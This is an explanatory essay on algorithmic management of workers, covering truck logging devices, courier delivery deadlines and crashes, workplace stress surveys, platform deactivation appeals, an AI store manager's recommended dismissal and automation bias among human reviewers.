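American truck drivers may drive up to 11 hours at a stretch. They used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. In December 2017 the US Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all large trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which is much harder to cheat. The department had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

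Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, tested that prediction with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. The rule changed little for many of the largest trucking companies, which had installed the devices years earlier, so the researchers used eight of them as a comparison group for the small firms that had to switch.

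Drivers began to obey the limits. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log, in 10.6 per cent of their checks on independent owner-operators before the rule, and in 6 per cent after strict enforcement began in April 2018. But owner-operators then had 11.6 per cent more crashes a week than in the same months of 2017, while large companies had slightly fewer. Owner-operators' weekly violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose by more than 40 per cent, from 248 to 356. The journal article's estimate for single-truck firms is lower, at 26 per cent.

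The likely explanation is that most of these drivers are paid by output. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles by driving 12 hours at 55 miles an hour, but logged only 11 hours. If he logs his hours accurately and stops after 11, he covers 605 miles and loses a twelfth of his income, unless he raises his average speed to 60 miles an hour. Long waits at loading docks add to the pressure to drive faster. These waits hurt small firms most because they can't afford to keep spare trailers at their customers' sites.

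Scott and his colleagues use a term from criminology, "offense displacement", for this switch from a monitored offence to one that the device doesn't track. The switch may do more harm than good, since the University of Arkansas summary describes fatigue as having a fairly limited link to fatal truck crashes and unsafe driving as having a much stronger one. However, *Large trucks*, from the American road safety institute IIHS, cites a national study in which drivers who had broken the hours rules were more likely to have precipitated their crash. It also describes the share of crashes that involve fatigue as uncertain.

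The evidence that the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate failed to reduce crashes is stronger than the evidence that it increased them. Across all trucks, crashes averaged 1,717 a week before the rule, 1,912 during the first months of light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement, according to The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD mandate actually increases accidents unsafe driving behavior says report*. The light enforcement ran from mid-December to March, when ice and snow would have caused more crashes anyway. The researchers adjusted for the amount of freight, but an index of national shipments doesn't measure how far each small firm's trucks travelled. The transport department reported fewer hours violations but said recent events made the effect on safety hard to assess, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*.

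The electronic log enforces a maximum number of driving hours, so it is almost the opposite of a quota, but it still matters for laws on pace because it shows how workers may respond when a rule limits one thing and their pay still depends on output. The researchers suggested making the hours rules more flexible. The federal trucking regulator has since introduced two pilot programmes to test whether drivers with more control over their schedules are safer, according to FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026). It has also withdrawn a proposal to limit trucks' speed mechanically, arguing that trucks moving slower than surrounding traffic are a hazard.

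Most of the people at risk in large-truck crashes don't work in trucking. Of the 5,340 people who died in these crashes in 2024, only 17 per cent were in the truck, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026).

### Couriers and the delivery deadline

Food couriers often work to a deadline that software sets for each order. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), which draws on interviews with couriers in China, describes a typical limit of about 30 minutes from the time the customer orders. If the restaurant takes 20 minutes to cook the meal, the courier has ten left. He can report the delay twice, and each report adds six minutes, which gives him 22. But the extra time applies only to that order, so the 20-minute wait still counts against the deadline of any other order he is already carrying.

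Chinese couriers often write online that they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time, according to *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, an analysis of their posts. They also often mention low pay per order. But people tend to blame their circumstances for their own offences, so comparing couriers who work under different conditions is more useful.

ETSC's *Road collisions more likely for takeaway riders in the gig economy* (2022) describes a British survey of 319 motorcycle couriers. Some found work through apps, and others were restaurant employees.

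| What riders reported | App riders | Employed riders |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure makes them more likely to speed | 56% | 39% |
| Time pressure makes them more likely to run red lights | 21% | 12% |
| Their phone distracts them | 57% | 21% |
| A collision damaged their vehicle | 25% | 7% |
| A collision injured someone | 11% | 6% |

The researchers partly blame payment per delivery. But if app riders on an hourly wage behaved like the employed riders, the share who speed under pressure would fall only from 56 to 39 per cent. The gap in phone distraction is wider, probably because app riders accept jobs on their phones. A wage alone wouldn't fix that if the app kept sending offers to riders in traffic. The survey is small, and the difference in injuries depends on a few dozen riders at most. People who take more risks may also be more likely to choose app work.

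QUT (2022) reports that its researchers observed 2,274 bicycle couriers and 1,127 private cyclists in inner Brisbane. About a quarter of the riders who met a red light didn't stop, with little difference between food couriers and private cyclists. This is good evidence against the idea that couriers are unusually reckless. But someone who rides all day meets many more red lights than someone cycling to work, so the same habit is more likely to injure a courier. The researchers also noticed that contractors, who are paid by the job, more often had a phone visible than couriers on an hourly wage.

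The largest of these is a New York City survey. *A Price Too High* (Laskaris, Hussein and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 1,650 app couriers. About 22 per cent had been hurt in an assault or had suffered a work injury that made them miss work, lose consciousness or need medical care. The figure was 28 per cent for those whose main job was app delivery and 10 per cent for those who delivered on the side.

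People who depend on delivery work also spend more time on the road, and more of them ride electric bikes or mopeds. After adjusting for weekly hours, vehicle and personal characteristics, the researchers found that injuries were still 1.6 times as common among dependent couriers. They suggest that these couriers work more intensely and take more risks. Part of the difference may come from time on the road, because the survey put everyone who worked 40 hours or more in one group, so the adjustment couldn't separate a 40-hour week from a 70-hour one. Among riders of bikes and mopeds alone, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. The survey didn't measure deadlines or penalties, so it can't show which feature of the apps is dangerous.

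The work itself is clearly dangerous. The city estimated that couriers on two wheels die at a rate of 36 per 100,000 full-time workers a year, about five times the rate in construction. *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, a research review, cites a study of 18 Chinese cities in which the arrival of delivery apps was associated with 611 more road incidents and 51 more deaths per city each year. Those figures include the effect of many more couriers on the road, which would be dangerous even with generous deadlines.

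### How much of the danger comes from pay

Companies set dangerous delivery deadlines before they used algorithms to manage drivers. In 1993 the pizza chain Domino's dropped its 30-minute delivery guarantee in the United States after a jury awarded nearly $80 million to a woman whom one of its drivers had hit while hurrying.

Low pay can have a similar effect, because drivers who don't earn enough from a normal day have more reason to speed. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, studied drivers at a large American trucking company that had raised its mileage rates. Better-paid drivers had fewer crashes, even after the researchers adjusted for experience and other differences.

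New York offers a better test for couriers. Couriers there earned an estimated $4.03 an hour before tips until the city introduced a minimum of $17.96. In Streetsblog NYC's *Labor gains delivery workers say new minimum wage lets them ride safely* (2024), the head of a workers' group said the group was using the new rate to build "a culture of safety". This testimony comes from people who campaigned for the rule, and the city could learn much more by comparing crashes per hour worked before and after it. If couriers crashed less while their deadlines stayed the same, pay would be the likely reason.

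Pay probably explains a large part of the risk, since truckers and couriers have a financial reason to rush. It can't explain all of it, because employed riders also speed to meet deadlines. The software adds to the danger by setting the deadline, sending offers to riders in traffic and recording lateness without always recording its cause. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* lists piece pay, late penalties and bad reviews among the pressures on couriers. Couriers face these all at once, so researchers can rarely say how much harm ratings do by themselves.

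Fear of deactivation has a clearer effect on reporting than on crashes. ZNetwork's *Food delivery workers labor conditions are abysmal* describes a Georgetown University study of about 40 couriers in Washington, DC. Several said they don't report crashes because they fear losing work. One received a violation from DoorDash for an incomplete delivery after a car hit her and left her with a concussion. In Gothamist's *NYC delivery workers report high rates of injury and assaults*, a delivery company spokesman said couriers can decline an offer without penalty if they can't complete it safely, but that doesn't help a courier who is hit after accepting one.

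These studies are mostly about food couriers. Ride-hailing drivers also depend on ratings and are paid by the trip, but their passengers may complain about speeding, so the results may not apply to them.

### Stress in offices, shops and call centres

Europe's best data on stress come from the EU survey of 70,000 people described earlier. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) uses it to group employees by the kinds of software they work under. For about 7 per cent, technology tracks their movements and software directs their work. These jobs are common in transport and industry. For another 9 per cent, mostly in offices, software monitors what they do on their computers and evaluates their performance. About 2 per cent experience all four practices.

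The researchers compared each group with people who use digital tools but experience at most one of these practices. Workers who experience all four reported stress levels 0.18 standard deviations higher. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would move an average worker from the 50th percentile for stress to about the 57th. Workers whom software tracks and directs reported levels 0.08 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average worker to the 53rd percentile. The office group was no more stressed than the comparison group.

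These estimates adjust for country, occupation, income and several other factors, but not for night work, which is much more common among the tracked and directed workers. Some of their extra stress may therefore come from lack of sleep.

The office result is surprising, given how much people dislike keystroke logging. But workers can report only the monitoring they know about, and the office category could combine well-paid finance staff with call-centre agents who must account for every minute. Other research does find a small effect. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*, combined 70 samples and found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress. Monitoring would then explain only about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between workers.

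Software that directs tasks or sets the pace seems to matter more than software that monitors workers. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed the same EU survey and found that direction and pace-setting had the strongest links with intense work and a loss of discretion. Workers who experienced several practices at once tended to fare worse.

The harm also varies by country. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal de Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found it almost exclusively in central and eastern Europe. The researchers attribute the difference to labour market institutions in the west. If they are right, this supports giving workers more bargaining power. But the regions also differ in wages, industries and the kinds of firms they attract.

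### What a single survey can't show

In a 2025 survey by the EU's workplace safety agency, 29 per cent of workers reported stress, depression or anxiety caused or worsened by their job, and 48 per cent said digital tools set their pace, according to EPRS's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026). These figures don't show whether the same people gave both answers, or whether those people were already stressed before the tools arrived, as they might be in a badly run call centre that buys monitoring software because its staff keep quitting.

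Surveys can also miss harmed workers who have quit. Suppose monitoring makes 20 of a call centre's 100 agents badly stressed, and 15 of them leave. A survey would then find five stressed agents among the remaining 85, or 6 per cent. If ten agents are badly stressed at a call centre of the same size without monitoring, and two of them leave, a survey would find eight among 98, or 8 per cent. The monitored workplace would look healthier although twice as many of its agents had become badly stressed.

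In a survey of 451 people in Malaysia, delivery riders reported worse physical wellbeing than office workers but better psychological and social wellbeing, according to Monash Lens' *Gig economy*. Riders may value working without a boss nearby. Those who hated the job may also have quit before the survey.

Following people before and after a change avoids much of this problem. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) did this in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, a study of shop and restaurant workers in Seattle, where a 2017 law required large chains to post rotas two weeks ahead and pay extra for late changes. The workers' sleep and reported wellbeing improved relative to those of similar workers in other cities. This is stronger evidence than the European surveys that limiting how employers schedule work can improve health, whether a manager or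 a program writes the rota, although the study didn't test monitoring.

### Systems that make work safer

Some monitoring clearly helps drivers. *Use of a Video Monitoring Approach to Reduce At-Risk Driving Behaviors in Commercial Vehicle Operations* (Hickman and Hanowski, 2011) studied two American companies whose vehicles had cameras that saved a video after a sudden manoeuvre. When managers began using the videos to coach drivers, the rate of dangerous events fell by 37 per cent at one company and 52 per cent at the other. The study had no separate control group, but the in-vehicle monitoring trial described earlier had one and also found that coaching worked.

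Fatigue alarms have produced even larger effects. In *The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations* (2017), Fitzharris, Liu, Stephens and Lenné tested a device that detects when a truck driver is falling asleep. Warning the driver reduced fatigue events by 66 per cent, and alerting the company as well reduced them by 95 per cent. These events are signs of drowsiness, so crashes may fall by much less.

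Software that assigns work can reduce crashes too. Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Trust under Pressure*, found that accident rates fell by 60 per cent when food couriers adopted an AI dispatch system, possibly because couriers who don't have to compare offers on a phone can watch the road. The effect was larger for less experienced couriers. The study is the best evidence that algorithmic management itself can protect workers, though it covers only one kind of system in one industry.

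The helpful devices measure danger more directly. A driver can comply with an electronic log by speeding, and a courier can meet a deadline by running a red light, but a driver can avoid setting off a fatigue alarm only by staying awake. Employers should therefore check what workers might do to improve a number before attaching consequences to it.

Whether workers can slow down without losing work probably matters more. A fatigue alarm is of little use to a driver who will lose the next job if he stops to sleep. Courier apps can make it possible to slow down, and some already do. One of the Chinese couriers said the app allowed about half an hour more when it rained.

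The fatigue alarm worked better when the company received alerts, and coaching depended on a supervisor seeing the video, so there are safety reasons to let employers see this data. But the couriers in Washington hid their crashes because they expected the company to punish them. This suggests that a fatigue alarm is more useful when a manager responds to an alert by giving the driver a later start rather than a warning letter, which gives him a reason to cover the camera. The studies didn't compare these two responses, so this is an inference, but a company could easily test it.

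Governments can also penalise the platform instead of the courier for traffic violations. Police usually fine the courier who runs a red light. Suppose the fine is $50 and they catch him once in 100 times, so each red light costs him 50 cents on average. If a late delivery costs him $2, he still gains by running the light to arrive on time. *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries*, a mathematical model illustrated with data from a Chinese platform, suggests penalising only the platform, because it decides how quickly to promise the food. This would give the platform a reason to promise dinner in 40 minutes instead of 30, although a very high penalty could lead it to stop serving some areas.

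## Can workers contest decisions made by software?

The couriers in Washington, DC, who kept quiet about their crashes were afraid of losing their accounts. They would have less to fear if they could count on getting a wrongly closed account back. To contest a decision successfully, a worker has to find out it was made, learn the reasons for it, see the data behind it, reach someone who can reverse it, and recover the pay lost in the meantime.

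The platforms' own appeals can fail at any of these steps. At least in the cases that qualified, most drivers who had a trained representative, and a neutral arbitrator as a last resort, have got their accounts back. But workers can't appeal a decision they never learn about, as when the software offers a courier less work.

### From a closed account to back pay

A driver who learns he has been deactivated only when he can't log in to the app has lost the chance to respond while still earning. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes nearly 350 surveys of deactivated drivers that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance collected and a civil rights group analysed. Most of the drivers had received no prior notice and could not appeal successfully. Since January 2025, Seattle has required delivery apps to give workers a specific reason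 and 14 days' notice before closing an account, except in cases of egregious misconduct, according to the Fair Work Center, a local workers' rights group.

To contest a decision, a worker also needs to know the specific reason for it. A message that gives only "fraud" or "safety" as the reason is too vague to answer. If a driver knew that the complaint concerned a red light on Friday evening, he could look for dashcam footage. Most of the deactivated workers who answered a survey for Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) said they had received no explanation or an inadequate one.

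Drivers who are locked out of an app often need evidence stored in it to contest the decision. In *FareShare*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) studied how the Drivers Union in Washington State handles appeals. To claim lost pay, union staff need a driver's earnings for the previous 12 weeks. They used to photograph each week's earnings page on the driver's phone and type the figures into a spreadsheet, which they couldn't do if the driver was completely locked out. The researchers built a tool that collects the records through an outside data company. It cut the time needed to gather the records from 25 minutes to two and a half, and the time to prepare a report from two or three hours to two minutes. In three months, 178 accounts signed up, although the platforms' security warnings frightened some drivers who tried to connect.

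An appeal requires someone with the authority to grant it. Platform workers in the United States usually appeal through the app or by email, to call-centre staff who have little authority to overturn a decision, according to Human Rights Watch. Stephen Normandin's appeal to Amazon Flex was handled in a similar way. In a 2021 report to the city of Seattle, the Drivers Union wrote that "rights alone have little impact" unless drivers have support in using them. The union has an interest in this conclusion because it provides that support, but Normandin's unsuccessful appeal is consistent with it.

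A driver who gets his account back has still lost the money he would have earned while locked out. Under Washington's rules, the union takes the driver's earnings from the 12 weeks before the deactivation, divides them by 84 days and multiplies the result by the number of days he was locked out. A driver who had earned $8,400 averaged $100 a day, so for 60 days he would be owed $6,000, plus 12 per cent interest. If the platform neither supplies his earnings nor accepts the union's figures, the rate is $200 a day. The platform therefore has a good reason to hand over a driver's records only if he averaged less than $200 a day.

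UNLEASH (2021) reports that when Uber dismissed Abdifatah Abdalla, a London driver, it alerted the city's transport authority. He lost his private-hire licence, so he couldn't legally work for Uber's competitors either.

### A "purely symbolic" review

Even drivers with lawyers can struggle to learn why they lost their accounts. One of three rulings the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued in April 2023 concerned four Uber drivers, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact, and they lost a significant part of their income, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers denied committing fraud and asked Uber for the data and reasoning behind its decisions.

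Uber argued that people had made those decisions. A spokesperson had said in 2021 that deactivations involved "manual reviews by our specialist team". If the court accepted this argument, Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply, and Uber would not have to explain its software's logic. A lower court had accepted it in March 2021.

The appeal court, however, found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court (2023), a set of London barristers' chambers whose account favours the drivers. Uber had not explained what qualified its reviewers to judge fraud, and the reviewers had closed the accounts without hearing from the drivers. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

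Uber lost because it could not show that human review of the files had made a difference, not because the court found that nobody had looked at them.

The drivers' union, ADCU, says a court ruling required Uber to tell drivers which factors had counted against them and how much weight each carried, at an aggregate level. Companion rulings gave drivers access to the logic that Uber and Ola used to match them with passengers, detect fraud and set prices, according to *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, from the University of Amsterdam's information law institute (IViR).

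In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. The court ordered the company to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers* (Faragher, 2023). Uber's revenue in 2024 was $43.9 billion, so it took in the equivalent of the daily penalty about every three seconds.

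The money must have mattered a great deal to the two drivers, but they had asked for information, and the court ordered its disclosure. A driver who received a complete explanation would still have had to persuade Uber or another court to reopen his account. This helps explain why Dubal found that the drivers couldn't turn their victories into systematic protection.

### What an 80 per cent reversal rate means

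A Seattle ordinance that took effect in July 2021 let Uber and Lyft drivers challenge unwarranted deactivations of their accounts with a union's help, and a state law extended the system to all of Washington from 2023. A driver can phone, email or visit the union's office. A representative interviews the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's own language, and the union's lawyers ask the company for its reasons. Most cases end in a settlement. If the two sides can't settle, a panel that includes a neutral expert decides whether the company had just cause, and it can order back pay.

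*Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), a University of Washington study of 1,420 cases conducted with the union, found that 80 per cent of drivers who qualified for representation had their deactivations overturned. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues report that more than 1,400 drivers had returned to work through the process and recovered about $3.5 million. That is an average of about $2,500 each, or less than two weeks at the $200 daily rate.

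The reversal rate covers only the decisions that drivers appeal, so it can't show how often platforms are wrong overall. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts, 200 drivers appeal and 160 of them win, a reversal rate of 80 per cent. If all 800 drivers who didn't appeal deserved to lose their accounts, the platform was wrong about 160 of the 1,000, or 16 per cent. If none of them did, it was wrong about 960, or 96 per cent.

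Drivers who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, because a driver who really did rent his account to a friend may not bother, and the rules exclude some cases altogether. But plenty of people with good cases also give up, especially if they speak little English or find other work. The union represents drivers from a workforce of tens of thousands, according to the Washington State labour department's guide, *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*.

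A reversal may not mean the platform made a mistake. The company may settle because arbitration costs more than the driver's back pay, or because a passenger who complained truthfully doesn't want to testify. A driver whose insurance had expired may get his account back by renewing it.

Closures are also only some of a platform's decisions. If the platform in the example considered 20,000 complaints and closed 1,000 accounts, its 160 proven mistakes are 0.8 per cent of its decisions. Some of the 19,000 complaints it dismissed may have been about dangerous drivers it should have removed, but appeals don't reveal those mistakes because drivers who keep their accounts have no reason to appeal.

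The Seattle figure is good evidence that the appeal is worth having, though it is a poor measure of the platforms' overall accuracy. Uber told The Columbian that it has "a rigorous evaluation process, controlled by humans", but more than a thousand drivers got a different decision once someone argued for them.

The study also suggests that some of the mistakes come from bias and false complaints. It reported racial bias in how the companies deactivate drivers, according to the union's press release in The Stand's *UW study* (2023). Many of the 16 drivers in its focus groups had lost their accounts over complaints that the researchers described as invented, retaliatory or prejudiced. The sample is too small to show how common this is. But even software that counts complaints perfectly will punish a driver for a false one, just as Amazon's rating system could punish a courier for a locked gate.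 Seattle's law for delivery workers would help that courier, because it bars apps from deactivating workers based only on customer ratings.

Two sets of figures on driver appeals in New York differ sharply, but both could be roughly right. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports the Independent Drivers Guild's claim that more than 4,000 drivers got their accounts back in a single year through its process, or 90 per cent of the cases it opened. Uber couldn't confirm the 4,000. In the taxi alliance's survey, most drivers failed to win an appeal, a finding the guild dismisses as "erroneous data". Drivers may well win with the guild's help but lose when they write to the app alone, and the guild can choose which cases to open.

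A 2023 Human Rights Watch survey comes closer to measuring wrongful deactivation, because it included workers whether or not they had appealed. It covered 127 people in Texas who worked for apps such as Uber, DoorDash and Instacart. Platforms had deactivated 40 of them at least once, and nearly half of the 40 said the platform eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch regards this as a sign of a high error rate.

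The paper warns that its sample isn't random and that the results don't generalise to other workers. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The sample also probably makes the platforms look worse than they are, because workers removed for good reason are less likely than those who were cleared to be doing app work, where researchers can find them. Workers who were wrongly and permanently removed may be missing too, which would bias the figure in the platforms' favour.

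| Who was counted | Share reversed or cleared | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle drivers who qualified for representation | 80% | Drivers who didn't appeal or didn't qualify |
| Cases the New York guild opened | 90%, by its own count | Drivers who went elsewhere or whose cases it didn't open |
| Deactivated workers in the Texas survey | Nearly half | People who had left app work |

Australia may eventually provide better numbers. Since 26 February 2025, some platform workers there have been able to bring unfair deactivation claims to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. No reversal rate comparable to Seattle's appears to exist yet, and a simple one could be misleading. The commission dismissed one Uber driver's claim because he had lost his account in 2020, before the law applied, according to FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), a summary of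 the decision. It dismissed another claim because the applicant hadn't completed the form or paid the fee and didn't answer its messages (FairWorkMate, 2026). Such a rate would include both as defeats for the worker, though nobody had considered whether the platform treated them fairly.

A third Australian case, which FairWorkMate also summarises, was heard on the merits. Passengers had accused an Uber driver of inappropriate questions, verbal abuse and dangerous driving. Uber produced the complaints and its messages to the driver, who disputed some of the allegations and said he had never received certain notifications. A driver can't make these arguments when all he gets is an app notification that he broke the rules.

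### The shop worker and the AI manager

In August 2026, an AI agent reportedly fired a worker at Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* calls it the first time an AI had fired a human, although platforms had been closing drivers' accounts automatically for years. The agent, Luna, is built on Anthropic's Claude and runs the shop, which the start-up Andon Labs opened to find out how such agents behave.

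The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. For months it only gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training. Staff at Andon Labs then told it to look for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning, then dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

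Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspects that the humans led Luna to its decision. That suspicion seems fair. In a story excerpted in the California State Senate's *AI fired an S.F. store employee. Will California crack down on 'robobosses'?*, McNerney, who wrote California's new act, responded that nobody should lose a job to a machine without "human beings at least looking at that record", which humans did in this case.

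The worker was in some ways better placed to object than most deactivated drivers. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections (Fortune, 2026), so the worker could complain to people at the company. There was also a written policy and a series of warnings. The worker could have pointed out that the shop had tolerated the lateness for months and then enforced a forgotten rule. A British tribunal might take that seriously if the employee qualified for protection. In California, where most employment is at will, the worker may have had no grounds to contest the decision, whether a person or software made it.

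The grounds for this dismissal include something new, the question the managers asked the software. A language model may answer "Is this person still a good fit?" differently from "What does the policy say we should do next?" Someone contesting such a dismissal would need to see what the managers typed as well as what the software replied. Andon Labs has the conversation logs, which are a better record than most workers could get from a human manager's memory. Asking the software to reconsider would be less reliable. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it recommended the dismissal, but by December the screen in the shop named Claude Fable 5.2, so an appeal to Luna would have gone to a different model.

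### Fewer offers and nothing to appeal

Software can cut a worker's income by moving him down a list, and unlike someone who is fired, he may not know it has happened. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers who stay on marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork for months while invitations from clients dwindle. Upwork says that its Job Success Score affects where a freelancer appears in search results. A freelancer whose score slips may drop from the first page to the fourth without being notified, because the platform still considers his account in good standing.

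Suppose an app offered a courier 40 jobs in a week in March and only 28 in a week in May, when he worked the same hours. If offers to other couriers in his area fell by a quarter, he should have expected 30, which leaves little to explain. If theirs fell by only 5 per cent, he should have expected 38, ten more than he got. He can't tell which happened, because he sees only his own offers. Even a shortfall of ten might have an innocent cause, such as his habit of refusing long trips.

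Wang suggests that platforms keep records linking any change in a worker's ranking or eligibility to a date, a type of job and the amount of work available at the time. A reviewer could then tell a fall in demand from a decision by the software. Such records would make the Platform Work Directive's right to an explanation more useful to workers who get fewer assignments. But workers have to suspect something before they can ask, and when a decline is spread over hundreds of searches, there is no single decision to ask about.

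A regulator can avoid that problem by examining the whole system. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did this with Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence" score and let those with higher scores book their shifts earlier. Couriers with low scores kept their accounts but could choose only from the hours the others didn't want.

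In 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million in a case that covered about 19,000 couriers. It found that the company had not properly told them how the system worked or ensured that its results were accurate. It also found that the company had given them no way to get a human to intervene and to contest the software's decisions, including those that shut them out of work.

The Garante opened a second investigation after a courier died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Foodinho then sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million over its treatment of more than 35,000 couriers. Foodinho had sent the same message whenever it blocked or deactivated an account, with no mention that the courier could challenge the decision. The authority again found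 that couriers had no adequate way to contest their scores or the assignment of orders. It also found that the app had shared couriers' locations with other companies, and it banned Foodinho from using their facial data to check who they were.

The Garante told Foodinho to rewrite the message and to have trained staff check the software's decisions. The main advantage of this approach is that no courier had to prove that he personally had lost shifts. Its weakness is that the fines, about €140 per courier each time, went to the state, and a courier who had spent a year with the worst shifts got none of the money. The second decision came three years after the first and repeated much of it, so the first fine had evidently not fixed the problem.

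### What platforms have reason to withhold

Companies have some good reasons to keep their explanations short. If Uber announced that it investigates any driver who carries the same passenger more than five times in a day, people who fake trips to collect bonuses would stop at five. The EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their rankings, but not details that would let people manipulate those rankings.

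This argument justifies keeping the rule secret much better than it justifies keeping the evidence secret. A driver accused of faking trips already knows which trips he took, so telling him which ones looked suspicious reveals little about the rule. He might then explain that the passenger was a dialysis patient who travels to the same clinic three times a week. The Amsterdam court's order roughly follows this distinction, because factors with aggregate weights explain a decision without revealing the threshold that triggers it.

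Privacy is a stronger reason, because a passenger who reports a driver has often just shown him where she lives. Even the time of the trip could be enough to identify her. Uber told Work-Bites that it tries to give drivers enough information to respond without letting them identify the passenger, and that it designed its process with women's safety advocates.

A platform could let drivers contest a complaint without telling them who made it. It could name the week and the type of conduct, and a driver with a dashcam could then submit footage of all 60 of that week's trips. Or a neutral arbitrator could read the full complaint and question both sides separately. Both methods cost more than an automated email, and neither works well if the only evidence is one person's word against another's.

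Platforms also need to suspend some workers before they have finished investigating. If a passenger reports that her driver was drunk, he shouldn't keep driving for 14 days while he prepares his reply. Uber points out that safety regulations force it to restrict drivers whose documents aren't in order. Back pay makes immediate suspension easier to justify, since the platform can pay the driver for the lost days if the complaint turns out to be false. Uber and Instacart nevertheless sued to block Seattle's law for delivery workers, which includes back pay. A federal appeals court ruled against them in March 2026, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

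Washington State's agreement with Uber lets drivers appeal after losing access for three days or more, but not if Uber deactivated them for sexual harassment or sexual assault, according to Washington State L&I's *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. The exclusion spares victims from reliving the attack in front of an arbitrator, but it also gives a driver falsely accused of assault by a passenger fewer rights than one accused of running a red light.

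## Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

A worker who never appeals depends on whoever checks the decision before it takes effect. Laws that require a human decision-maker rely on that person to notice when the software is wrong and leave its output alone when it is right. Much of the research suggests that people do neither reliably. But some reviewers do much better than others, and how an employer organises the review also affects how well they do.

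### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence at hand contradicts it. Sometimes they follow bad advice, as when a manager approves a packer's dismissal although the maintenance log on her desk records a jammed conveyor. They can also miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. If her dashboard shows no fault, the same manager might not notice that a scanner has been dropping scans all week.

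People also reject good advice from software, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. A manager who once saw the software flag someone on approved leave may stop believing any of its flags, including an accurate one about a worker who has been scanning empty boxes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An employer could easily discourage corrections in the same way, with a form that lets a manager approve a dismissal in one click but requires a written explanation if she refuses.

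The EU's AI Act tries to counter automation bias by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to be aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses how hard this duty will be to enforce. Awareness may not help much, because older studies found that the bias persisted after training and instructions to verify the machine's output.

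### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green of the University of Michigan is the best-known critic of human oversight rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some protect a person's freedom to depart from its advice, and some require oversight to be "meaningful".

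Green argues that none of these rules does what legislators hope. A ban on relying solely on software encourages agencies to add a person who approves everything. Freedom to overrule the software does little good if people overrule it in the wrong cases. Rules on meaningful oversight usually call for the reviewer to understand the software, but in several experiments explanations made people trust it more even when it was wrong. The task itself is also odd, because an employer buys software expecting it to make better judgements than its managers, then asks those managers to check its work.

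His second objection is that a human reviewer can protect a bad system from criticism. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when people criticised it, the agency called it a "second opinion" that staff would check. The packer's employer, if criticised for using software that ignores conveyor jams, could similarly point to the manager who signs the letters. Green thinks that if nobody trusts a system to decide without frequent corrections, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

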